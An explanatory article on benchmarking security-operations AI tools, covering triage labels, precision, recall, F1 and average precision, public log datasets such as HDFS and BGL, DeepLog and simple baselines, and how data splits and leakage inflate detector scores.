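# Measuring AI tools for security operations: benchmarks for log anomaly detection, incident triage and threat-intelligence retrieval

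## Security operations tasks and the scores used to measure them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for attacks and responds to the ones it finds. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American not-for-profit research organisation MITRE, lists incident triage and threat intelligence among a SOC's main functions and warns that most organisations generate more data than a SOC can process. Software therefore has to do much of the filtering, and some of it now uses machine-learning models and language models. Before relying on these models, a SOC needs to know how often they are wrong and whether they tend to miss attacks or raise false alarms. Benchmarks are meant to measure this by testing models on a fixed set of cases with known answers and scoring the results by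 a set rule.

### One login, from log line to verdict

In a hypothetical case, an accountant at a firm in Lyon signs in to her work account at 08:02 on a Tuesday. At 09:10 the same account signs in again from a network address in Singapore. The service writes a line for each sign-in to its logs, which are time-stamped records, giving the time, account, address, device and result. Each line records an event. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, and gives user login attempts as one example. The password was correct both times, and nothing in either line marks the sign-in as hostile.

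Both lines go to the SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects and analyses logs from across the organisation and lets analysts search them. Log formats usually differ between sources. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of one source using "src_ip" where another uses "sourceAddress". Timestamps also have to be converted to a common time zone. In the accountant's case, an error of a few hours in one clock could distort the gap between the sign-ins, which is the only odd thing about them.

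Next, a detection rule or model looks for suspicious patterns. Microsoft's "atypical travel" detection compares the time between two distant sign-ins with the time the journey would take, and checks whether either place is unusual for that user. For a new user, it first needs a learning period of 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. It also ignores some obvious innocent causes, such as places where colleagues regularly sign in and virtual private networks (VPNs), which make traffic appear to come from somewhere else. Because 68 minutes is too short to travel from Lyon to Singapore, the detection raises an alert, which is a notice that activity looks suspicious.

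At 09:31 a second alert arrives. The account has opened far more files in the firm's shared storage than it usually does. Both alerts name the same account, so the software groups them into one case, called an incident. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) defines an incident as a set of alerts linked by shared evidence, such as a file or an address. NIST guidance uses the word more strictly, for an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises systems or information, or that breaks security rules. Under Microsoft's definition, an incident may turn out to contain nothing harmful.

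An analyst then does first-level (or "tier-1") triage, which is the first decision on whether to close an alert or incident or escalate it to more experienced colleagues. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may receive no further review, so an attack dismissed at this stage goes undetected, while each harmless alert that an analyst escalates takes up somebody's attention. The analyst on the accountant's case checks whether she is travelling and whether the address belongs to the company's VPN. Microsoft's *How To* guide to investigating risky sign-ins suggests keeping a database of known travellers and a list of the organisation's VPN ranges for these checks.

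The analyst may also look up the Singapore address in threat intelligence, which consists of reports and databases about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, gives each technique an identifier, such as T1078, "Valid Accounts", for logging in with somebody else's working credentials. A report linking the address to a known intruder could change the analyst's verdict on a login that otherwise looks like a business trip. Nelson and colleagues recommend threat information because it can expose activity that a SOC might have taken for benign.

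### Three tasks

The accountant's case contains three jobs that software can take over, and researchers test them separately.

| Task | Input | Output | In the login case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log classification | A log line, or a sequence of lines | Normal or anomalous, often as a score | Is the 09:10 sign-in unusual for this account? |
| Alert and incident triage | An alert or group of alerts, with some context | Close or escalate, or a label giving the reason | Does anyone need to investigate further? |
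| Threat-intelligence retrieval | A question, or a trace such as an address | Relevant reports, passages or identifiers, or an answer drawn from them | Who has used this address before, and what did they do next? |

Good performance on one of these tasks is weak evidence of good performance on the others. A log classifier processes every log entry, and nearly all of them are routine. A triage system receives only the events a detector has already flagged, which exclude plainly ordinary logins and tend to resemble attacks. A retrieval tool doesn't judge whether a login is malicious, and it can correctly find the requested report on a group that had nothing to do with that login.

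Newer products may combine these tasks in an agent, a language model that calls tools such as log searches over several steps before it answers. In a single run, an agent may read the raw log lines, fetch a threat report and give a verdict on the alert. If the verdict is wrong, evaluators cannot tell from it alone which task the agent did badly.

### Anomalies, attacks and the three triage labels

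An anomaly is a departure from what is usual or expected, while an attack is a deliberate attempt to do harm. The two overlap, but Nelson and colleagues warn that anomalies may be benign or malicious in origin. A sign-in from a business trip is as anomalous as one made with a stolen password. Attacks can also look normal. Some intruders use only the legitimate tools already on a system, a practice known as "living off the land", which the Australian Signals Directorate describes as hard to detect. Similarly, if the thief of the accountant's password had signed in from Lyon during office hours, with a familiar-looking device, the travel detection would not have raised an alert. A detector can therefore find every anomaly in a dataset and still miss attacks.

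Triage has to sort out what the anomaly meant, and two labels are often too few for that. The alert on the 09:10 sign-in could end in any of these ways:

- A thief in Singapore has the password. The alert is a true positive.
- The accountant's plane landed in Singapore at dawn, and the 08:02 sign-in came from a laptop she had left running in Lyon. The detection did what its designers intended, and the activity is legitimate. This is a benign positive.
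- The second sign-in came from her phone, in Lyon, and the location database had put the phone company's address in the wrong country. The alert is a false positive.

Names for the middle label vary, even within Microsoft. Its *View and Manage security alerts* calls it a "benign true positive" and gives the example of a penetration test, an attack staged with permission. In Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, an analyst who closes an incident must choose a classification, and the one for this label is "suspicious but expected". The other options include "undetermined" and separate false positives caused by incorrect alert logic from those caused by incorrect data. Researchers often write "benign trigger". The security firm Expel uses just "benign", and its example of a false positive, a login from a Kentucky address that was flagged as foreign, is similar to the case of the accountant's phone.

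False positives and benign positives need different remedies. After a false positive, someone should repair the rule or the data behind it. The rule behind a benign positive may be sound, in which case the SOC needs an exception for a known person, address or period. A real attack can pass through an exception, which is partly why Microsoft makes the automatic exceptions in Sentinel expire after 24 hours by default. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) argue in *99% False Positives*, an interview study of SOC analysts, that combining the two labels makes a working tool look broken.

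The distinction between benign triggers and false positives is not always clear. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Every sale set off an alarm for database attacks, because "drop table" is also a database command. Alahmadi and colleagues describe this case while discussing benign triggers, but by Expel's definition it would be a false positive, because the signature's logic does not match its intent.

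Failed attacks are also hard to label. If an intruder guesses at the accountant's password for an hour and never gets in, the alert is a true positive under the three labels because the activity is malicious, yet the SOC has no break-in to clean up. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, put such cases in a separate category and keep "true attack" for a successful compromise or actual damage. A system trained under one scheme and scored under the other would lose marks on failed attacks even if it labelled them correctly under the scheme it learned.

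### What a test consists of

Any test of these tasks has five parts, and changing one of them can change the score even if the system stays the same.

A benchmark starts with data, which may be logs and alerts from a working organisation or recordings of attacks that researchers staged on their own network. The choice of data determines which kinds of activity the test contains and the prevalence of attacks, meaning their share of all cases.

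The scoring treats the labels, also called the ground truth, as correct, but they come from someone's judgement or from a procedure. Freitas and Gharib use the grades that security analysts at Microsoft's customers gave to incidents in the course of their work. When an incident has conflicting grades, the majority grade becomes its label, and a tie counts as a true positive. Incidents without a grade are dropped. Tsegai and colleagues start from a recorded attack whose events are already annotated. They label an alert as an attack if it matches an annotated event and as benign otherwise, so an attack step that the annotators missed would count as benign.

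To test a system that learns from examples, researchers need to divide the data into training data, from which the system learns, and test data, which it has not seen. Freitas and Gharib use 70 per cent of their incidents for training, 10 per cent for choosing among settings (the validation set) and 20 per cent for the test. An off-the-shelf language model may need no training data from the benchmark, but there is a risk that its developer trained it on a public dataset that includes the test data.

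The test must also specify what data the system may use. The alert on the 09:10 sign-in is not enough to tell whether the user was a thief or a traveller; that requires other logs or the firm's travel records. Some benchmarks supply selected evidence with the alert. Tsegai and colleagues instead replay four days of recorded logs through a SIEM, give the system one alert, and let it search for the other evidence. They store the labels where its searches cannot reach them. This setup is closer to an analyst's job and tests the system's choice of searches as well as its final decision.

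Last comes the metric, the formula that turns a pile of right and wrong answers into a number.

### The basic metrics, worked through

Suppose a triage system decides on 1,000 alerts. Of these, 50 belong to attacks and 950 are benign, a group that here includes both false positives and benign positives, since an analyst would close either. The system's decisions form a confusion matrix, a table that sets decisions against labels:

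| | Attack | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Dismissed | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The four inner cells are usually called true positives (40), false positives (60), false negatives (10) and true negatives (890). In this matrix, "false positive" means that the triage system mistakenly escalated something harmless, whereas the triage label "false positive" means that the detector made a mistake in raising the alert. Some of the 60 alerts may well carry the triage label "benign positive" instead.

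The word "negative" can also mislead in another way. The Australian Signals Directorate defines a false negative for a SIEM as a real event that produced no alert. The matrix above covers only alerts, so it leaves out attacks that never raised one, and a triage tool can get a perfect score no matter how many of those attacks there were.

Six metrics follow from the matrix:

- Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are attacks: 40/100, or 0.40.
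- Recall is the share of attacks that the system escalates: 40/50, or 0.80.
- The false-negative rate is the share of attacks that it dismisses: 10/50, or 0.20. It always equals one minus recall.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here that is 0.64/1.20, or 0.53.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: (40 + 890)/1,000, or 93 per cent.
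- Negative predictive value is the share of dismissed alerts that are benign: 890/900, or 98.9 per cent.

Accuracy is the easiest of these scores to understand, but the least useful when attacks are rare. A system that dismisses every alert unread gets all 950 benign alerts right and all 50 attacks wrong. Its accuracy is 95 per cent, two points higher than that of the system that caught 40 attacks. The table also includes a cautious system that escalates only 25 alerts, 20 of them attacks, and one that escalates everything.

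| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System above | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 93.0% | 98.9% |
| Cautious system | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 96.5% | 96.9% |
| Dismiss everything | undefined | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Escalate everything | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 5.0% | undefined |

F1 exposes both of the do-nothing policies. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so perfect recall cannot make up for a precision of 0.05; an ordinary average would have given that policy 0.53 as well. (Precision for "dismiss everything" is zero divided by zero. F1 comes out at zero if one computes it directly from the cells, as twice the true positives divided by twice the true positives plus both kinds of error.)

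But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, even though one may matter more to a SOC. The two systems at the top of the table have the same F1, but one misses 10 attacks and sends analysts 60 harmless alerts, while the other misses 30 and sends them 5. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed attack would do and how many analysts are on shift, and F1 doesn't account for either.

Negative predictive value is the share of closed alerts that are benign, which a manager might want to know before letting software close alerts on its own. It should be compared with the score for closing every alert, which is 95 per cent here because 95 per cent of the alerts are benign. The first system's 98.9 per cent means about one attack in every 90 closed alerts, compared with one in 20 if every alert were closed. Precision also depends on prevalence, and falls as attacks get rarer even if the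 system still catches the same share of attacks and wrongly flags the same share of benign alerts.

Many detectors produce a score instead of a decision, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an alert goes to an analyst. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision, so each row in the table describes a system at one threshold. Average precision summarises performance across all thresholds.

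With three labels, the confusion matrix has nine cells, and each label has its own precision, recall and F1. Freitas and Gharib choose among their models by macro-F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. Mistaking a benign positive for a false positive lowers this score, although both incidents end up closed and no attacker benefits. Two systems with equal macro-F1 can therefore miss quite different numbers of attacks, and only the full matrix shows the difference.

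For retrieval, precision and recall are calculated from counts of documents. If an analyst's library holds eight reports on the group behind the Singapore address, and a search returns ten reports, including four of those eight, precision is 0.40 and recall is 0.50. Someone has to decide beforehand which reports are relevant, and that list is the test's ground truth.

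## Public log datasets and the simple detectors that do well on them

Log classification has the oldest public test data of the three tasks. Researchers have long compared detectors on the same few datasets, mainly logs from a file-storage cluster and several supercomputers. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, still lists three of them, HDFS, BGL and Thunderbird, among the datasets researchers use most for anomaly detection. Most of the anomalies in these logs are hardware and software failures, not attacks, and some very simple methods find nearly all of these anomalies.

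### From log lines to a score

Most log detectors work in four steps. The invented lines below are modeled on logs from the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which splits large files into blocks and spreads them across many machines.

| Message | Template | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving block blk_7 from 10.0.0.5 | A: Receiving block * from * | blk_7 |
| Receiving block blk_9 from 10.0.0.8 | A: Receiving block * from * | blk_9 |
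| Received block blk_7 of size 67108864 | B: Received block * of size * | blk_7 |
| Exception writing block blk_9 to 10.0.0.8 | C: Exception writing block * to * | blk_9 |
| Responder 0 for block blk_7 terminating | D: Responder * for block * terminating | blk_7 |

First, a program called a parser removes the variable parts of each message, such as addresses and block numbers, and keeps the fixed text, called the log template. Each template stands for one type of event. Parsing reduces millions of lines to a short list of event types, but it can remove details a security team needs. The accountant's sign-ins from Lyon and Singapore could well share a template, since the only suspicious differences between them are the address and the time.

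The detector then groups the lines. If they carry an identifier, such as a block number, it collects all lines with the same identifier into a session. Block 7 gives the session A, B, D and block 9 gives A, C. If the log has no useful identifier, the detector splits it into windows, such as one hour or 100 consecutive lines.

The third step turns each group into something a model can process. A count vector records how often each template occurs. For templates A, B, C and D, block 7 becomes (1, 1, 0, 1) and block 9 becomes (1, 0, 1, 0). A sequence also keeps the order of events. Some detectors skip the parser and use the words of the message. Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026), in *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*, lowercase the text, replace every digit with a zero and shorten each run of zeros to one, so that "Time 12:34:56" becomes "time 0:0:0". They then convert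 the words into numerical vectors, usually giving extra weight to the more informative words.

Finally, the detector gives each line or group a score and compares it with a threshold. The simplest method has no threshold to set and flags any event type that was absent from the training data. If that data held only successful writes, this method would flag block 9 because of template C. Another method flags a session whose event counts are too far from those of every normal session in the training data. A third checks whether each event plausibly follows the events before it.

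### DeepLog's next-event prediction

The best-known detector of this third kind is DeepLog, which Du, Li and colleagues introduced in *DeepLog* (2017). It uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence item by item and carries information forward. Du and colleagues train it only on logs from normal operation. If a normal log contains the event types 22, 5, 11, 9, 11, 26 and the model predicts each event from the previous three, the log supplies three training examples: 9 follows 22, 5, 11; 11 follows 5, 11, 9; and 26 follows 11, 9, 11.

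In use, the model reads the latest events and assigns every event type a probability of coming next. DeepLog ranks the types and treats the actual next event as normal if it is among the top *g* candidates. It allows several candidates because more than one event may legitimately come next. For example, after a program tries to reach another machine, the log may record either a wait or a connection. In the main HDFS test, Du and colleagues looked back ten events, set *g* to nine, and classed a whole session as anomalous if any event in it was flagged.

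Nine candidates is a lenient setting, since the version of HDFS in this test has only 29 event types, but the length of the sessions helps to explain the choice. With five candidates, the list already included 99.8 per cent of the normal events. But an HDFS session averages about 19 lines, so if the remaining errors fell independently, about 4 per cent of normal sessions would contain at least one, producing more than 20,000 false alarms in the test. With nine candidates, DeepLog raised 833 false alarms on 553,366 normal sessions.

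Du and colleagues trained on 4,855 normal sessions, less than 1 per cent of the total, and report an F1 of 0.96. Their baseline reached 0.94 by predicting the next event from a table of how often each event type had followed the one immediately before it.

DeepLog has a second model for the time since the previous line and for values that parsing removes from the template, such as durations. Du and colleagues tested it by slowing the network twice while a cloud system was creating virtual machines, and it flagged both slowdowns. The HDFS scores come from the event-order model alone.

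### Five datasets and the meaning of their labels

Four of the five datasets below are in Loghub, a free collection of logs. The fifth, Spirit, is available elsewhere. When He, He and Zhu (2020) described the collection in *Loghub*, it held 17 sets of logs, five with anomaly labels, and more than 380 organisations had downloaded it.

| Dataset | Origin | Lines | What carries a label | What counts as anomalous |
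|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | Storage cluster of 203 machines, over 38.7 hours | 11.2 million | A block's session | Faulty handling of the block, such as a write exception |
| BGL | BlueGene/L supercomputer, Lawrence Livermore, over 214.7 days | 4.7 million | A line | A message in an alert category |
| Thunderbird | Supercomputer at Sandia, over 244 days | 211 million | A line | A message in an alert category |
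| Spirit | Supercomputer at Sandia | 272 million | A line | A message in an alert category |
| OpenStack | Test cloud of ten machines | 1.3 million | A virtual machine's session | One of three deliberate faults |

The HDFS logs come from *Detecting Large-Scale System Problems by Mining Console Logs*, by Xu, Huang and colleagues. A cluster of rented Amazon machines produced the logs while running benchmark jobs, and Hadoop specialists wrote rules that sorted the data blocks into normal and abnormal. The rules marked 16,838 of 575,061 blocks, or 2.9 per cent, as abnormal. An anomaly can be an extra event or a missing one, as when the system deletes a block but fails to update its central index.

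*A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (Wittkopp, Wiesner and colleagues, 2021) reports that experts labelled the messages from the three supercomputers by hand. In BGL and Thunderbird, a dash in the first column marks an ordinary message, and any other entry gives the alert category. These machines are old; *SDLog* (2025), a study of sensitive information in logs, dates BGL to 2005.

Du and colleagues generated the OpenStack dataset by running a script that repeatedly created, stopped, restarted and deleted virtual machines on OpenStack, which is software for running a cloud. They also injected a network timeout and two kinds of error during deletion. The script's design had a large effect on the scores. Invariant mining, an older method, looks for fixed relations between event counts, such as one deletion for every creation. Because the script stopped and paused machines a random number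 of times, there were few such relations, and the method flagged almost everything, for an F1 of 0.05. With a script that only created and deleted machines, its F1 rose to 0.91. The same change lowered the F1 of principal component analysis, which flags unusual variation in the counts, from 0.87 to 0.03.

None of the five datasets was built around an intrusion. Du and colleagues argue that an attack is detectable if it changes how the system behaves and the logs reflect the change, as when an attack repeatedly crashes a server. This excludes attacks that look like normal use. To test intrusion detection, researchers have to use logs recorded during attacks.

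### One name, several datasets

Two papers that report results on "HDFS" may have used different data. The original release has about 12.6 million lines and the Loghub version about 11.2 million. Both contain the same number of blocks, so the average session has 21.9 lines in the original and 19.4 in the Loghub version. Some HDFS anomalies consist of a missing event, so lines that are missing for another reason could affect the result. A third version omits timestamps and block numbers, which rules out detectors that use them.

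The original and Loghub versions of BGL have the same 4,747,963 lines, but 348,698 are labeled anomalous in the original and 348,460 in Loghub's version. The difference of 238 lines is negligible in most comparisons, though it is larger than the total number of anomalies that the best simple detector misses. The original OpenStack logs are no longer available. Loghub's version has 207,820 lines, compared with the 1,335,318 that Du and colleagues describe. Other researchers have since issued a revised version because the logs were hard to use for anomaly detection.

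Grouping can alter a dataset much more than this. By a common rule, which *Try with Simpler* (2023) also applies, a window is anomalous if it contains a single anomalous line. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022) gives the resulting counts for BGL, from which one can work out the F1 of a detector that flags everything:

| Unit in BGL | Number | Share anomalous | F1 of flagging everything |
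|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 4,747,963 | 7.3% | 0.14 |
| 100-line window | 47,135 | 10.2% | 0.19 |
| One-hour window | 3,606 | 18.5% | 0.31 |
| Session | 69,252 | 45.3% | 0.62 |

An F1 of 0.60 would be a respectable start on single lines, but a detector with no skill can beat it on sessions. In Spirit, two-thirds of lines are anomalous, so a detector that flags every line gets an F1 of 0.80 without telling anomalous lines from normal ones. Nyyssölä and colleagues found an average F1 of 0.81 on Spirit across all their set-ups, the second highest of their seven datasets. But their other measure, the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal line, averaged 0.47 on Spirit, slightly worse than chance.

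### Counting events on HDFS

Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2024), in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*, examined how anomalies appear in six public log datasets. They concluded that most anomalies are not directly related to the order of events, and that high detection rates do not require advanced techniques. They also released code for several simple detectors, which on HDFS learn from a random 1 per cent of the normal sessions. The table compares the detectors' results with those that Du and colleagues report on a slightly different version of the data.

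| Detector | False alarms | Missed anomalies | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event type unseen in training | 95 | 10,773 | 0.53 |
| Unusual session length | 56 | 10,606 | 0.54 |
| Either of these two | 148 | 7,804 | 0.69 |
| Unusual pairs of successive events | 1,311 | 3,303 | 0.85 |
| Clustering of event counts | 1,373 | 164 | 0.96 |
| Du and colleagues' one-event baseline | 1,360 | 739 | 0.94 |
| DeepLog | 833 | 619 | 0.96 |

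Clustering event counts ignores the order of events, and its detection step took about three seconds. It missed about a quarter as many anomalies as DeepLog but raised 540 more false alarms.

On this dataset, a model that learns the order of events can barely improve on one that only counts them. Of the 16,838 anomalous sessions, 316 have exactly the same event counts as some normal session, so counting alone cannot separate them. Seventeen of those also have their events in the same order as a normal session. Knowing the order can therefore help detect at most 299 more anomalies, or 1.8 per cent of the total.

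The 0.96 for clustering is the best F1 over a range of thresholds. Finding the best threshold requires labels for the test data, which an operator with a new system does not have, so the figure is an upper limit for this method on this data. Du and colleagues used one default setting for DeepLog's main result and found that moderate changes to it made little difference, although they too reported the best result over many settings for the older methods in their comparison. The near tie shows that event counts hold enough information to separate most HDFS anomalies from normal sessions, but not that a count detector with a threshold chosen in advance would equal DeepLog. The two checks in the table that need no tuned threshold, unseen event types and session length, reach only 0.69 when combined.

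### Unseen events on BGL

On BGL, the simplest detector is enough. Landauer and colleagues' code picks about 1 per cent of the normal lines (43,992) at random and lists their event types. It then flags any remaining line whose event type is not on the list. This method has no threshold that could be tuned on the test data.

| | Anomalous | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 348,532 | 4,912 | 353,444 |
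| Not flagged | 166 | 4,350,361 | 4,350,527 |
| Total | 348,698 | 4,355,273 | 4,703,971 |

Recall is 348,532/348,698, or 99.95 per cent. Precision is 348,532/353,444, or 98.6 per cent, and F1 is 0.993. The detector wrongly flags about one normal line in 890. Over the log's 215 days, that is roughly 23 false alarms a day, which one operator could probably check. The more than 1,600 correctly flagged lines a day would be a bigger burden, unless other software grouped them by cause.

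The method works because normal and anomalous lines in these logs rarely have the same wording. Wittkopp and colleagues found 802 templates among BGL's normal lines and 58 among its anomalous ones, with only 10 in both. About 80 per cent of the anomalous lines have a template that never occurs on a normal line. Nearly all the others have a template that is anomalous at least nine times out of ten, and a 1 per cent sample of normal lines can easily contain no example of it.

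Thunderbird and Spirit are more extreme. In the first five million lines of each, Wittkopp and colleagues could identify more than 99 per cent of the anomalies from the template alone. One template accounts for 99.9 per cent of the anomalous lines in the Thunderbird sample, and two disk-error messages account for 99.4 per cent in the Spirit sample. A detector that flagged only those two messages would have a recall of 0.994 on the Spirit sample while missing every example of the other 21 anomalous templates. Recall per line therefore mostly measures whether a detector catches the faults that produce the most lines, and missing a rare fault that produces one line barely lowers it.

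The BGL result was good partly because the training lines came from the whole seven months, so they included normal event types that appeared only late in the log. When Du and colleagues instead trained DeepLog on the first 1 per cent of normal lines, it still caught essentially all the anomalies, but it also flagged 40 per cent of the normal lines, so precision was 0.16. How researchers split the data, and whether the same patterns appear in both the training and test data, can therefore matter more than the choice of model.

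Somebody also had to know beforehand that the training lines were all normal. Nyyssölä and colleagues tested a similar detector that looks for unseen words, character fragments or event types, and it did no better than chance when they left anomalies in the training data. An operator may be able to pick a period when a supercomputer ran without faults, but it is harder to be sure that no intruder was in a network while the training data was being collected.

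### What the datasets are still good for

The datasets are still useful despite these results. Operators of large systems need to detect failures, including disk errors that a very simple program can spot. The datasets also give every detector the same input, so researchers can see where a method fails. Nyyssölä and colleagues ran 672 combinations of dataset, method and preparation, five times each. Detectors of unseen terms did exceptionally well on Thunderbird, Spirit and a related supercomputer log called Liberty, but poorly on HDFS. Landauer and colleagues' code shows the same pattern for BGL and HDFS. Parsing into templates helped on HDFS and hurt on Thunderbird and Spirit. Results depended so much on the dataset that Nyyssölä and colleagues decline to recommend any method for general use and advise practitioners to look at what has worked on similar data.

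The datasets are a sounder basis for comparing detectors' speed than their accuracy, because the time a program needs to process a line does not depend on whether the label is right. However, Ali, Boufaied and colleagues note in *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection* that most evaluations look mainly at detection accuracy. On one desktop computer, Nyyssölä and colleagues' fastest set-up prepared the whole BGL log in about 47 seconds, then trained the detector and scored every line in less than 4 more. Using whole words was on average more than three times as fast as parsing into templates.

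A large system can produce, for example, 50 gigabytes of logs an hour, according to He and colleagues. At that rate, it would produce as much data as the whole of BGL, 0.7 gigabytes, in 51 seconds, so the fastest set-up could just about keep up on a single desktop. DeepLog took about a millisecond per line on a 2017 workstation, or more than 80 minutes for BGL. Newer hardware would shorten that, but a SOC would still have to ask what it gains from the extra computation.

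Small datasets can also mislead about how hard a detector is to run in production. *Experience Mining Google's Production Console Logs* describes how Xu and colleagues later applied their methods to Google logs that were five orders of magnitude larger than their Hadoop logs and had almost 20 times as many message types. Several versions of the same software could also be running at once, so a message type that was new to the detector might simply come from an update.

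## How the division into training and test data changes a log detector's score

Test data contains more messages that are new to a detector if the detector was trained only on the start of a log, as DeepLog was on BGL, than if its training data was drawn from the whole log. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors with fixed settings on several training-test splits of HDFS and BGL. One detector was almost perfect on shuffled BGL data, but its score fell by more than half when the test data came from a later period than the training data.

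### Average precision

Xiao and colleagues mainly report average precision (AP), which scores a detector's ranking and so needs no threshold. To compute it, one goes down the list from the most suspicious case, notes the precision so far at each real anomaly, and averages those values. Suppose a detector ranks ten windows, three of them anomalous, and puts the anomalies first, third and sixth:

| Rank of the anomaly | Anomalies found so far | Precision so far |
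|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 6 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

AP is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50)/3, or 0.72. The general formula is AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ, where Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall after the first n cases. Recall rises only when the next case is an anomaly, so normal cases add nothing to the sum, but they lower the precision at later anomalies.

A perfect ranking scores 1. On a long list, a random ranking scores about the same as the proportion of anomalies, which is 0.03 for HDFS sessions and 0.10 for 100-line BGL windows. AP also gives the most weight to the top of the list. If the three anomalies had come first, second and tenth, AP would have been 0.77, higher than before, even though the last anomaly would have been at the bottom.

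### Three kinds of split, and leakage

A random split assigns sessions or windows to the training and test sets at random. A group-disjoint split groups cases that share a property, such as identical event counts, and puts each whole group in one set or the other. A chronological split puts everything before a certain point in the training set and the rest in the test set.

The main danger is leakage, where test cases, or facts about them, reach the training stage. This happens most directly when lines from one session are split between the training and test data. *LogSemFuse* (2026) prevents this by assigning each whole session to one set or the other, but a session in the test data may still be an exact copy of one in the training data. Shuffling a log also lets a detector train on events that happened after those it is tested on.

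Leakage can also happen during preparation. If researchers build the list of templates from the whole log, the detector's inputs reflect messages that appear only later, even if every test label stays hidden. *LogCDM* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Yoo, 2026) sets a strict rule against this. The parser, template list, score scaling and threshold must all come from training and validation data, and any template that first appears in the test counts as unknown.

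In 2023, *Try with Simpler* still described shuffling logs before the split as the widely used method, but it used a chronological split because that is closer to practice. *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) also adapts language models on earlier logs and evaluates them on later ones.

### The 2022 warning

Le and Zhang's *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* measured how the split affects the scores of five neural-network detectors. For BGL, they cut the log into one-hour windows, used 80 per cent for training, and compared a random split with a chronological one.

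| Detector | Training labels | F1, random | F1, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | Normal only | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| LogAnomaly | Normal only | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| PLELog | Normal, plus unlabelled data | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| CNN | Normal and anomalous | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| LogRobust | Normal and anomalous | 0.98 | 0.97 |

DeepLog's score fell entirely because of false alarms; its recall rose from 0.90 to 0.99. The published rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 6 of 593 normal windows in the random test and about 456 of 810 in the chronological one. DeepLog treats any new event type as an anomaly, and the later part of the log contains many of them. Its F1 of 0.43 in the chronological test is only a modest improvement on the 0.30 it would have scored by flagging every window.

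LogRobust and CNN had the advantage of training on labelled anomalies, which a SOC may not have. They also represented messages with word vectors from a model trained on other text, which gave them some information about new messages made of familiar words.

Le and Zhang also report that DeepLog's F1 on BGL rose to 0.998 when they grouped lines by computer node instead of by hour. They suggest this is because events within a session are more closely related. But their dataset summary lists the session split as random, so leakage may explain some of the gain.

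*Srovnání metod pro detekci anomálií v log datech* (Sedláček, 2025), a master's thesis from Brno, compared many methods on HDFS, BGL and Thunderbird. Scores were lower and varied much more when the data was in time order than when it was shuffled.

Nyyssölä and colleagues found that shuffling raised the mean F1 of a supervised decision tree from 0.79 to 0.96, but raised the mean for their unsupervised detectors only from 0.60 to 0.61. This is nearly the reverse of Le and Zhang's result, in which the detectors that used anomaly labels lost least without shuffling. Nyyssölä and colleagues suspect that the amount of training data explains the difference, since they mostly trained on only 5 per cent of each dataset. The difference may also have other causes. They used the test labels to find the best threshold for each run, which would hide any loss caused by an old threshold that no longer suits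 new data. Many of their unsupervised runs were also poor under either split, so their scores had less room to fall.

### HDFS with its repeated patterns kept apart

Xiao and colleagues' six detectors all train on labelled anomalies. Three use only the event counts. Logistic regression adds up a weight for each event, random forest combines the votes of 200 decision trees, and XGBoost builds 300 trees in turn, each correcting the errors of those before it. The fourth is an LSTM, the type of network used in DeepLog, and processes the events in order. The last two apply logistic regression and XGBoost to the words of the templates. Each word has a vector learned from the templates, and a session's vector is an average over its messages that gives rarer words more weight.

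The 575,061 sessions in HDFS contain only 589 different sets of event counts. In one random split that Xiao and colleagues checked, 99.95 per cent of the roughly 172,500 test sessions had the same counts as some training session. Very few anomalous sessions share their counts with a normal one, so a lookup table of the training sessions' counts and labels would score nearly as well as any of these detectors.

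For the harder test, Xiao and colleagues grouped sessions with identical counts together and assigned each whole group to training, validation or test. The table gives mean AP over five runs with different random seeds and includes the BGL results.

| Detector | HDFS, random | HDFS, groups apart | BGL, random | BGL, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, logistic regression | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
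| Counts, random forest | 1.000 | 0.743 | 0.998 | 0.388 |
| Counts, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Event order, LSTM | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Words, logistic regression | 0.982 | 0.725 | 0.916 | 0.205 |
| Words, XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

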